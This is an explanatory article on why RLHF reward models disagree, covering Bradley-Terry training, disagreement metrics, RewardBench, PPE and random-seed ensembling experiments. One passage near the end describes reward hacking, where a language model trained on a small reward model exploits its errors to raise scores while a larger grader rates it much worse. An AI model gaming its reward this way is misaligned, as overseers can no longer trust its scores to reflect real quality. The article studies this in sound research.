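# Disagreement among reward models scoring the same responses

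## What does a reward model learn about "helpful" and "harmless"?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to turn a raw language model, which only predicts how a text continues, into an assistant. They want the assistant to be helpful and harmless, but nobody has a formula for either quality, and people cannot read and grade every response that training produces. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human grades. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

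Reward models often disagree. Two models can match human choices about equally often on a benchmark and still rank the same two responses in opposite orders. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten highly ranked open reward models and concluded that even similarly trained ones are not interchangeable.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a plan for a three-day water fast. Response A gives a plan, with warnings about who should not fast and when to stop. Response B declines to write one and suggests talking to a doctor. One reward model scores A higher, and another scores B higher. One model's training may have gone slightly wrong, or the words "helpful" and "harmless" may not determine which response is better.

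### From raters to preference pairs

A reward model learns from people's choices between responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

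*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) uses comparisons from two separate tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based job and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the response they didn't pick counts as the better one. The core dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

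Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmful" and mostly let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task did tell raters to look for a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. They also said that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A rater following those instructions could defend choosing either answer to the fasting question, because A tries to help directly and B sends the user to an expert.

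Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers' labels about 63% of the time on about 320 examples, where chance would give 50%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. These figures come from different groups of people labeling different material, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the instructions. In both projects, though, a second person would have reversed more than a quarter of the labels.

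Some choices about what "helpful" and "harmless" mean are made in the labeling instructions, before a reward model is trained. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. Those two priorities could easily favor different responses to the fasting prompt. The team also stopped asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would use it.

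Meta's team made a different choice for *Llama 2* (2023), its family of open chat models. It gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. It also left out of the safety data every pair in which the rater had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. If a rater had marked the fasting plan unsafe but still chosen it over a safe response, that judgment would have been left out of the reward model's safety data.

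### From preference pairs to a score

The reward model starts as a pretrained language model, called its base model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word from the network's internal state, with a small layer called the scoring head, which outputs a single number. In the usual design, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the head reads the internal state at the last token of the response. The reward model therefore relies on layers inherited from the base model to pick up nearly everything it can about fasting, doctors or warnings. Meta's team saw this as an advantage and built its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they scored and be less likely to reward invented facts.

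Fitting the network requires an assumption that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose one reward model gives the fasting plan 1.4 and the refusal 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of raters would choose the plan. A second reward model gives the plan −0.3 and the refusal 0.9. The difference is −1.2, so this model predicts that 23% would choose the plan.

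Training pushes these predictions toward the labels. For each preference pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and training adjusts the network's weights to make the average over all pairs small. Under the first model, the pair costs 0.37 if the rater chose the plan and 1.17 if the rater chose the refusal. If many raters judged this exact pair and 69% of them chose the plan, a score difference of 0.8 would give the lowest possible average loss, so in principle the difference encodes how people split.

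In practice, most pairs have only one label, so the training data doesn't show how raters split on the fasting question. The network has to estimate the split from similar pairs. Bai and colleagues tested such estimates by checking whether score differences predicted how often raters agreed with the model's ranking. The match was very close for models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

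### Why raw scores do not compare

The loss contains only differences, and this leaves something free. Take any reward model and add a constant C(x) to all its scores for prompt x. Then

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss. Scores of 1.4 and 0.6 fit the data as well as −8.6 and −9.4. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so one reward model may give low scores to everything about fasting and high scores to everything about poetry, while another does the reverse and fits equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the statistics of choice models. Raters never choose between a fasting plan and a poem, and without such comparisons the data give no basis for comparing scores across the two domains.

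A reward model is therefore not "an absolute measurement device", as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. If one model gives the fasting plan 1.4 and another gives it −0.3, the scores don't show which model rates the plan more highly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into an ensemble, because the minimum or median of the scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant. They fixed this with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair toward centering on zero. Scores of 1.4 and 0.6, for example, would drift toward 0.4 and −0.4.

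Ouyang and colleagues also shifted all their scores by the same amount so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero, but this does not remove the constants for individual prompts.

Reward model scores are meaningful only for comparing responses to the same prompt. The size of the difference between two scores depends on how confident that model's scores tend to be, so it is safer to compare how models order the responses. Measures of disagreement therefore mostly count pairs that two models rank in opposite order, or correlate the models' rankings.

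### One number for two qualities

The label on a preference pair records which response the rater preferred, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of Bradley-Terry training, because the objective fits the label without capturing which qualities decided it or how much each one mattered. Two raters might prefer a refusal to a fasting plan, one because fasting is risky and the other because the plan is badly written, and both would produce the same label. The reward model must learn how to trade off help against harm from many such labels, though no rater ever stated that tradeoff.

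Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict enough to affect a reward model's accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would be right about half the time, so a helpfulness model that scores well below half is systematically ranking the more harmful response higher, presumably because full compliance with a bad request looks a lot like help. Training on both datasets largely fixed this, and larger models handled the mixture better.

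Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the same Anthropic data to study 54 small reward models, some trained on helpfulness alone, some on harmlessness alone and some on both. On a test set of prompts that should be answered rather than refused, the harmlessness-only models ranked the answer above the refusal about 6% of the time. The paper also gives a real counterpart to the fasting case. For a request involving an email, the harmlessness-only model scored a refusal higher, while the helpfulness-only model and the model trained on both scored the informative answer higher.

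The mixed models also did poorly, getting right only 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one specialist got right. These figures make the mixed models look worse than they are. When two specialists rank a pair in opposite orders, one of them has to be right, so the mixed model is compared with the better of two guesses on every item. The networks were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues had already found that the tension eases as models get larger.

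Another option is to train separate models for helpfulness and safety. Meta's team did this for *Llama 2*, reasoning that a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as good responses from bad. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model reached 63.2% accuracy and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model did slightly better, with 64.5% to the helpfulness model's 62.8%.

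Training requires a single score, so Meta used a rule to choose between the two. It used the safety score if staff had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Which score counted for the fasting plan would therefore depend on the tag and the threshold. Using one threshold also assumes that safety scores are comparable across prompts, which the ranking loss alone does not guarantee. When Meta checked the threshold against labeled data, 89% of the responses it caught were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

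Other teams have separated helpfulness from harmlessness in different ways. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters judge the two separately, and an adjustable weight balances them during training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a large helpfulness model and a much smaller safety model, each with its own head and preference data. All these designs make the trade-off visible, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the two.

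### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Meta fine-tuned early versions of its chat model on responses selected this way and later added reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much.

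For a single reward model, the per-prompt constant is harmless in both uses. It doesn't change which of n responses scores highest, and in reinforcement learning it raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount. The order of A and B does matter, because best-of-n would give the user the fasting plan with the first reward model and the refusal with the second. Reinforcement learning would train the assistant to tend toward whichever response its reward model scores higher.

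By 2026, responses were scored both by scalar reward models and by LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade responses, often against a written rubric. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, uses automatically written rubrics to compute rewards for training a 9-billion-parameter model. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a judgment from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated data have little noise but a lot of bias.

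### Why two reward models might split

The two reward models could disagree about the fasting question for several reasons, and more than one may apply. Their training runs may have used different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They may have started from different base models, with different tendencies on medicine, risk and refusal. Their preference data may have covered different prompts, so that one was trained on many diet questions and the other mostly on attempts to extract dangerous instructions. The raters may have had different instructions, or different views about how much risk an adult may choose to take. Or the meaning and use of "helpful" and "harmless" may not settle which response is better, even for someone who knows all the facts about the user and about fasting.

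## How is disagreement between reward models measured, and what do benchmark scores reveal about it?

Researchers measure disagreement by giving two reward models the same responses and comparing the results. For example, *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores that two widely used open reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, gave to answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Four of the answers are below. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles that year, and Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah won the men's doubles. Jack Sock is a wrong answer.

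| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 score | Skywork V1 rank | ArmoRM score | ArmoRM rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1 | 0.084 | 1 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 2 | 0.031 | 4 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 4 | 0.032 | 3 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 3 | 0.035 | 2 |

### Four measures on one table

Skywork V1's scores here span 18 points, while ArmoRM's scores span 0.053, so the measures below either use only the order of the scores or rescale them first.

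The flip rate is the share of preference pairs that two reward models rank in opposite orders. For example, four responses (Djokovic, Sock, Cabal and Farah) make six pairs. Both models rank Djokovic above the other three and Sock above Farah, so they agree on four pairs. They disagree on whether Cabal ranks above Farah and whether Cabal ranks above Sock, so the flip rate is two in six, or 33%.

Kendall's tau uses the same counts: the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, the flip rate equals (1 − tau)/2, so the two measures contain the same information. Unrelated rankings have a flip rate of 50%, so 33% is a lot of disagreement.

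Best-of-n agreement is how often two models give their top score to the same response out of n. With all four answers available, both models pick Djokovic. There are four possible sets of three answers, and the models agree on the three that include him. In the fourth set, Skywork V1 picks Cabal and ArmoRM picks Sock, which is a wrong answer. Agreement is therefore 100% for n = 4 and 75% for n = 3. For n = 2 it is 67%, which equals one minus the flip rate. This measure suits best-of-n sampling because it depends only on each model's top choice.

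The last measure is the correlation of standardised scores. Each model's scores are standardised by subtracting their mean for the prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. In the order of the table, Skywork V1's scores become 1.70, −0.23, −0.77 and −0.70, and ArmoRM's become 1.73, −0.65, −0.61 and −0.47. Multiplying the two scores for each answer and averaging the products gives a correlation of 0.97, even though the models order a third of the pairs differently. The correlation is this high almost entirely because both models score the answer Djokovic far above the other three. Among those three answers, the correlation is −0.60. Scores should be standardised separately for each prompt, because each model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

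The flip rate also has a weakness, because it counts a near-tie the same as a large gap. ArmoRM scores Cabal and Farah only 0.001 apart, and both answers are right, so that flip means little. But in the flip between Cabal and Sock, ArmoRM ranks the two answers wrongly.

Software settings can change which of two responses a reward model scores higher. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, published in Interconnects, describes a strong, correctly implemented reward model that got 76.4% of 985 pairs right when they were processed one at a time and 77.6% when they were processed in batches of 20. At least 11 pairs changed order although the model stayed the same. The RewardBench team considers an error of 1 to 3% unavoidable in most such results, so when two different models order a percent or two of pairs differently, the gap may not reflect a real difference between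 them.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

Most published figures compare each reward model with an answer key, not with another reward model. The usual figure is accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the key. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a set of prompts and a way of drawing pairs. It warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those the language model produces during training. A flip rate also depends on the prompts and pairs used, and can mislead for the same reason.

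RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first benchmark built for reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled 2,985 pairs, largely from existing test sets, with manual checks. Its four main sections fix the right answer in different ways:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's response against a weaker one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's against that of Alpaca 7B, a small early open model.
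- Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists largely of trick items, where the wrong response is well written but answers a slightly different question.
- Safety (740 pairs) has 490 pairs in which the safe response, usually a refusal, is right. In the other 250 the prompt only sounds dangerous and an answer is right. One of these asks how to describe an assassination in a novel.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets working code against buggy code, and reference solutions to math problems against wrong ones.

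The overall score averages these sections and adds older preference test sets at half weight.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. Each item outside the Ties subset has one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest.

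| Domain | Prompts | How the authors fixed the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote over many attempts, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | A rubric for when to decline, then a manual check |
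| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The authors wrote questions with several right answers |

Asking a reward model to pick the best of four responses, rather than the better of two, lowers scores by itself. Random guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. A model that scores the right response above any single wrong one 94% of the time would put it first 83% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. The real drop would probably be smaller, because all three comparisons use the same score for the right response.

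In the safety items, the right response always declines, at least in part, and the three wrong ones always comply. A reward model that simply favored refusals would therefore do well on them, but RewardBench's 250 harmless prompts would expose that bias.

Ties contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". According to Viswanathan and colleagues, 60% of its score depends on ranking every right answer above every wrong one. The other 40% depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, which penalizes a model for scoring equally good answers very differently. Both models in the Wimbledon example would fail the first requirement because they rank Sock above Farah.

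ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, the highest of the open reward models that Lambert and colleagues tested in 2024. Viswanathan and colleagues report that by June 2026 the top scores were 94% on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2.

### Why accuracy does not give disagreement

Suppose every pair in a test has one right order. If two reward models disagree on a pair, exactly one of them is right. Let a and b be their accuracies, and let c be the share of pairs that both get right. The first model alone is right on a − c of the pairs and the second alone on b − c, so

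disagreement = a + b − 2c.

The overlap c, the share of pairs both models get right, cannot exceed the smaller of their accuracies a and b, so the models disagree on at least |a − b| of the pairs. If both accuracies exceed one half, c must be at least a + b − 1, so the models disagree on at most 2 − a − b of the pairs. If their errors are independent, c = ab and the disagreement is a + b − 2ab.

| Accuracies | Least possible disagreement | If errors are independent | Most possible disagreement |
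|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 94% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| 69% and 69% | 0% | 43% | 62% |

Two highly accurate models must agree on most items, because each makes few errors. At 69%, about the best score so far on real users' votes, accuracy puts almost no limit on how often two models disagree. The same limits apply to choosing one response from four, so two models at 84% could choose differently on anywhere from 0 to 32% of items. These limits strictly hold only within a single subset, because both benchmarks average scores across sections to get an overall score.

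Three pairs of the Wimbledon answers have a correct order, each pairing a winner with Sock. Skywork V1 gets two of them right and ArmoRM gets one. Both get the Farah pair wrong, and this shared error counts as agreement, so they disagree on only one pair, the fewest their accuracies allow.

Subset scores sometimes show disagreement that an overall score hides. Lambert and colleagues tested two chat models, Tulu 2 70B and StableLM 2 12B, whose word probabilities can serve as reward scores because of how their developers trained them. The models scored 83.9% and 82.6% on the Safety section, which by itself shows only that they disagreed on at least 1.3% of pairs. But on the 250 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, Tulu got 90.4% right and StableLM 56.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least 84. The gaps on all five safety subsets add up to disagreement on at least 121 of 740 pairs, or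 16%, and the true figure could be much higher.

LLM judges show a similar pattern. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts on the same items. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku agreed on 87.5% of them, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash agreed on only 63.3%. When the researchers reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, the judges mostly changed their verdicts on different items. In every pair, both judges changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the items where at least one did. The paper concludes that accuracy alone does not justify replacing one judge with another.

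### What the answer keys leave out

Because benchmarks score reward models against an answer key, their builders remove items that lack a clear right answer. The RewardBench team told its checkers that fewer samples were better than contradictory ones. A refusal could not be the right response in the sections on general ability, though checkers were to expect refusals for safety.

One discarded item closely resembles the fasting question. The prompt asks the model to play a doctor and diagnose intense abdominal pain. In one response, the model says it is not a licensed professional, urges the user to see one, and then offers general suggestions. In the other, it immediately gives recommendations, including ibuprofen and acupuncture. The original ratings favored the cautious response, but Lambert and colleagues removed the pair because it overlapped with refusal behavior. That was reasonable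 for a benchmark, but it excluded the kind of case in which the more helpful response might not be the more harmless one.

RewardBench 2 is stricter about excluding disputed items. Malik and colleagues dropped about 30% of the factuality items because two language models disagreed about the best response. For the safety items, they used an existing taxonomy of requests that a model should decline but left out the categories they thought debatable, such as subjective matters and underspecified queries. They wanted the benchmark to be conservative wherever users might disagree about what a model should do.

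Some benchmark items still have debatable answers. One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer key lists a refusal as correct. One could reasonably argue that a person who plans to build one anyway is safer with good hygiene instructions. In RewardBench, the 37 hardest pairs from one source differ mostly in style, and the team accepted the existing ranking if there was some reason for it.

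Still, most items in these benchmarks have an answer that nearly everyone would accept, so when two reward models disagree on one, one of them probably made a mistake. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that "helpful" and "harmless" have settled meanings, because people had already removed most of the cases that would test this. Two models could agree on nearly all of RewardBench and still disagree about the fasting plan.

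### Real users' votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Half of it consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type any prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages. The other half has 2,555 prompts from existing tests in math, coding and other subjects, each with 32 responses that a program can mark right or wrong.

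Reward models are far less accurate on the votes than on RewardBench. The best one, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes, and an ensemble of LLM judges matched 68.6%. Each pair has only one vote, so these figures reflect both the models' errors and differences between voters. Even a perfect model of average preference would miss many votes. Lambert and colleagues had noted that accuracy on older preference test sets is limited to 60 to 70% for the same reason.

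PPE therefore keeps contested cases that RewardBench removes, but these are mainly about helpfulness. Frick and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove potentially harmful conversations, so PPE probably contains few disputes about harmlessness.

PPE also reports Kendall's tau, but between two rankings of 20 language models, one based on a reward model's choices and the other on human votes. Athene-RM-70B reaches 0.82 even though it gets a third of individual votes wrong, because errors on individual pairs largely cancel when added up over thousands. A tau of 0.82 here therefore does not imply a 9% flip rate on responses.

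### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

Frick and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict what happens after training. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a separate copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response it scored highest became the chosen response in a preference pair, and a lower-ranked one became the rejected response. The team trained each copy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on such pairs. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena along with three unmodified models and collected 12,190 votes.

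The trained models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced a model that did no better than the starting model. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted Arena scores best, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when the team focused on each reward model's weakest categories.

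Nine models are very few for estimating a correlation. The team also chose them because they scored well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any real relationship harder to see. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that high RewardBench scores do harm. The spread in Arena scores is more informative, because only the reward model differed between the nine runs and users could tell some of the results apart.

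RewardBench 2 covers a much wider range of reward models. Malik and colleagues used 113 of them for best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on tests such as math and coding. The link was weak for reinforcement learning. They used each of 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before reinforcement learning. Nine of the reward models came from the same model family and had seen similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ran from about 50 to 69, but the models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, and did best at best-of-16 sampling, but the models trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4.

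The team found the same pattern with the original RewardBench and PPE, and attributed it mainly to the mismatch between the reward model's base model and the model being trained. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that scores on existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of trained models. They recommend testing reward models on many comparisons, with responses from a variety of language models.

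The two training experiments are more consistent than they first seem. A benchmark score can identify a bad reward model and help in choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling, but it does not show which of several good reward models will train the better assistant. Assistants with similar average scores after training can still differ, because an average over nine tasks can hide opposite tendencies on a request like the fasting plan.

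## How much do reward models disagree when only the random seed differs, and does averaging remove it?

The most direct way to measure training noise is to train the same reward model several times, changing only the random seed. The copies share raters, labeling instructions and preference data, so none of these can explain why two copies rank a pair of responses differently. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google ran the main controlled experiment of this kind in 2023, on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

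### Twenty-five copies of one reward model

A reward model is trained in two stages, each with its own seed. The base model learns to predict general text in pretraining, then learns from preference pairs in fine-tuning. The Google team pretrained five copies of T5, an older family of language models, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

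The pretraining seed determines both the starting weights and which sample of a large collection of web text the model trains on. No copy trained on the whole collection, so copies with different pretraining seeds trained on different samples of the same kind of text.

The team used three tasks. For helpfulness, they used half of Anthropic's 44,000 comparisons and kept the other half for training the assistant. The second task, TL;DR, used human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The third scored whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with it.

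The 25 3-billion-parameter models were so similar in accuracy that it gave almost no basis for choosing among them. They averaged 69.2% on held-out helpfulness pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The team then had the reward models score fresh responses from a small chat model and checked how often two of them put the same response first. These are the results for the largest helpfulness models:

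| Responses to choose from | Agreement, different pretraining seeds | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.2% | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 74.6% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 53.6% | 63.5% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 43.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% |
| 32 | 34.5% | 46.6% | 3.1% |

With two responses, the flip rate works out to about 19% for models with different pretraining seeds and 14% for models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. On the Reddit summaries, the rates were 22% and 14%.

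Disagreement was not much lower among larger models. From the smallest to the largest helpfulness models, the flip rate across pretraining seeds fell from 19.5% to 18.8%, while the flip rate within a pretraining seed rose from 11.5% to 14.0%.

The low agreement on 16 responses is less serious than it sounds, because two models can pick different responses that are both good. A random response to a helpfulness prompt scored 0.59 on average. The response that a 3-billion-parameter model scored highest out of 16 received an average of 2.10 from that model and 1.82 from models with other pretraining seeds, so about 81% of the improvement over a random response remained. With models that shared the pretraining seed, 89% remained. The rest is systematic error, since each model overrates the responses it selects.

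### Why equal accuracy leaves room for disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues explain these results by underspecification, a term they take from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training data are underspecified when they fit many models equally well and those models behave differently on new inputs. About 22,000 preference pairs constrain how a reward model scores responses like those in the pairs, but leave much undetermined about how it scores other kinds of responses. Many models can fit the pairs well, and the seed affects which one training produces.

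Suppose that in many preference pairs the better answer is also longer, more cautious and more specific. A network could fit those labels by rewarding length, caution, specificity or some mixture of them. Each would do about equally well on held-out pairs of the same kind. The fasting plan from the first section is longer and more specific, while the refusal is more cautious, so different mixtures would rank the two differently.

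The observed flip rate of 19% is less than half of the 43% expected from two models with 69% accuracy and independent errors. This suggests that the copies make many of the same mistakes, although the comparison is loose because the team measured accuracy on one set of responses and flips on another.

### Why disagreement grows during reinforcement learning

On the summarization task, the team tracked the disagreement while training a language model with a reward model. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point was weak. It was clearly lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

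A score can be thought of as the sum of a part that all copies share and a part specific to one copy. Reinforcement learning raises the total, and responses with a very high total tend to have a high specific part too, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the most. Other copies lack that specific part, so they give the same responses lower scores. The language model's responses also become less like anything in the preference data as training continues, so the labels constrain the copies' scores less and less.

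As a language model settles into one style, its five summaries of a post probably become more alike, so a small difference in scores is enough to reorder them. This may account for some of the measured disagreement, and the rank correlation doesn't separate it from real divergence between the reward models.

The damage was visible with the smallest helpfulness reward models, which had 220 million parameters. Assistants trained on a single one of these models with a moderate penalty (0.1) scored 1.43 on average when graded by a larger reward model. With a penalty a quarter as strong, they scored −0.35, even though weaker penalties let training push the small model's own scores higher. This is reward hacking, in which the language model exploits its reward model's errors.

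### Repetitions on larger models

Research from 2025 and 2026 partly repeats earlier work. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on collecting preference data more cheaply, checked stability by training the same 8-billion-parameter reward model with five random seeds and testing each copy on RewardBench 2. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1 points for the overall score, 3.6 for Safety and 7.2 for Ties.

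The team also trained five copies with the same seed to see how much variation comes from rounding and hardware. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.4 points overall, 0.6 on Safety and 0.8 on Ties. The seed therefore accounts for most of the variation between runs.

If two runs typically differ by about 4 points on Safety, they must disagree on at least about 4% of its 450 items, and the real figure could be much higher because errors on different items can cancel out in the score. The fixed-seed runs averaged 9 points higher on Safety and 5 points lower on Focus than the varied-seed runs, yet the overall averages were less than a point apart. The Safety gap is larger than the reported spread between seeds would suggest, so something besides the seed may have differed. All these runs started from the same pretrained model and trained only a small set of added weights, so they can't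 show how much the pretraining seed matters.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses varied widely across the ten models on all four RewardBench sections. The models therefore differed by more than the arbitrary constants that Bradley-Terry training leaves free, since those constants don't affect the gap.

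The paper calls the ten models independently trained, which overstates their independence. The team trained one complete reward model, then froze it and trained ten scoring heads on top, each with 2,048 weights. Fitting such a head to fixed features normally has a single best solution, so long enough training should have brought the ten close together. Their differences probably reflect random starting weights whose effect the training was too short to remove. A large variance in the gap also doesn't show how often the order of two responses flips, and the Google experiment is much better evidence on that.

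### How much averaging removes

Averaging the scores of several copies should cancel whatever is peculiar to each one. The Google flip rates allow a rough estimate of how far this goes. Suppose that the gap between the scores of two random responses follows a bell curve. If the gaps from two reward models have correlation c, then

flip rate = arccos(c) / π.

A flip rate of 18.8% implies c = 0.83, and 14.0% implies c = 0.90. So about 83% of the variation in score gaps is common to all copies, 7% comes from the pretraining seed, and 10% comes from the fine-tuning seed.

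Averaging five copies that share a pretraining seed cuts the variance from fine-tuning to a fifth but leaves the variance from pretraining unchanged. Two such averages, built on different pretraining seeds, would still disagree about which response is better in about 14% of pairs, compared with 19% for single models. If the five copies in each average had different pretraining seeds, both sources of variance would shrink and the disagreement rate would fall to about 9%. This rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so reaching 2% would take about 100 copies, each with its own pretraining seed. These figures are estimates derived from the published disagreement rates.

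Eisenstein and colleagues did measure whether ensembles of five reward models select better responses. They combined scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The table gives win rates for the mean. A selected response wins if it scores higher than an ordinary response from the same language model. Best-of-n sampling used 64 summaries or 32 helpfulness responses.

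| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

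Ensembles helped every time, and more so when their members had different pretraining seeds, but the gains were modest. Five 770-million-parameter models, with roughly the same total number of parameters as a single 3-billion-parameter model, did about as well as it did on summaries and slightly better on helpfulness.

The grader in this table was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share errors with the models it grades. The team therefore repeated the comparison at the largest size with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was no longer significant on helpfulness.

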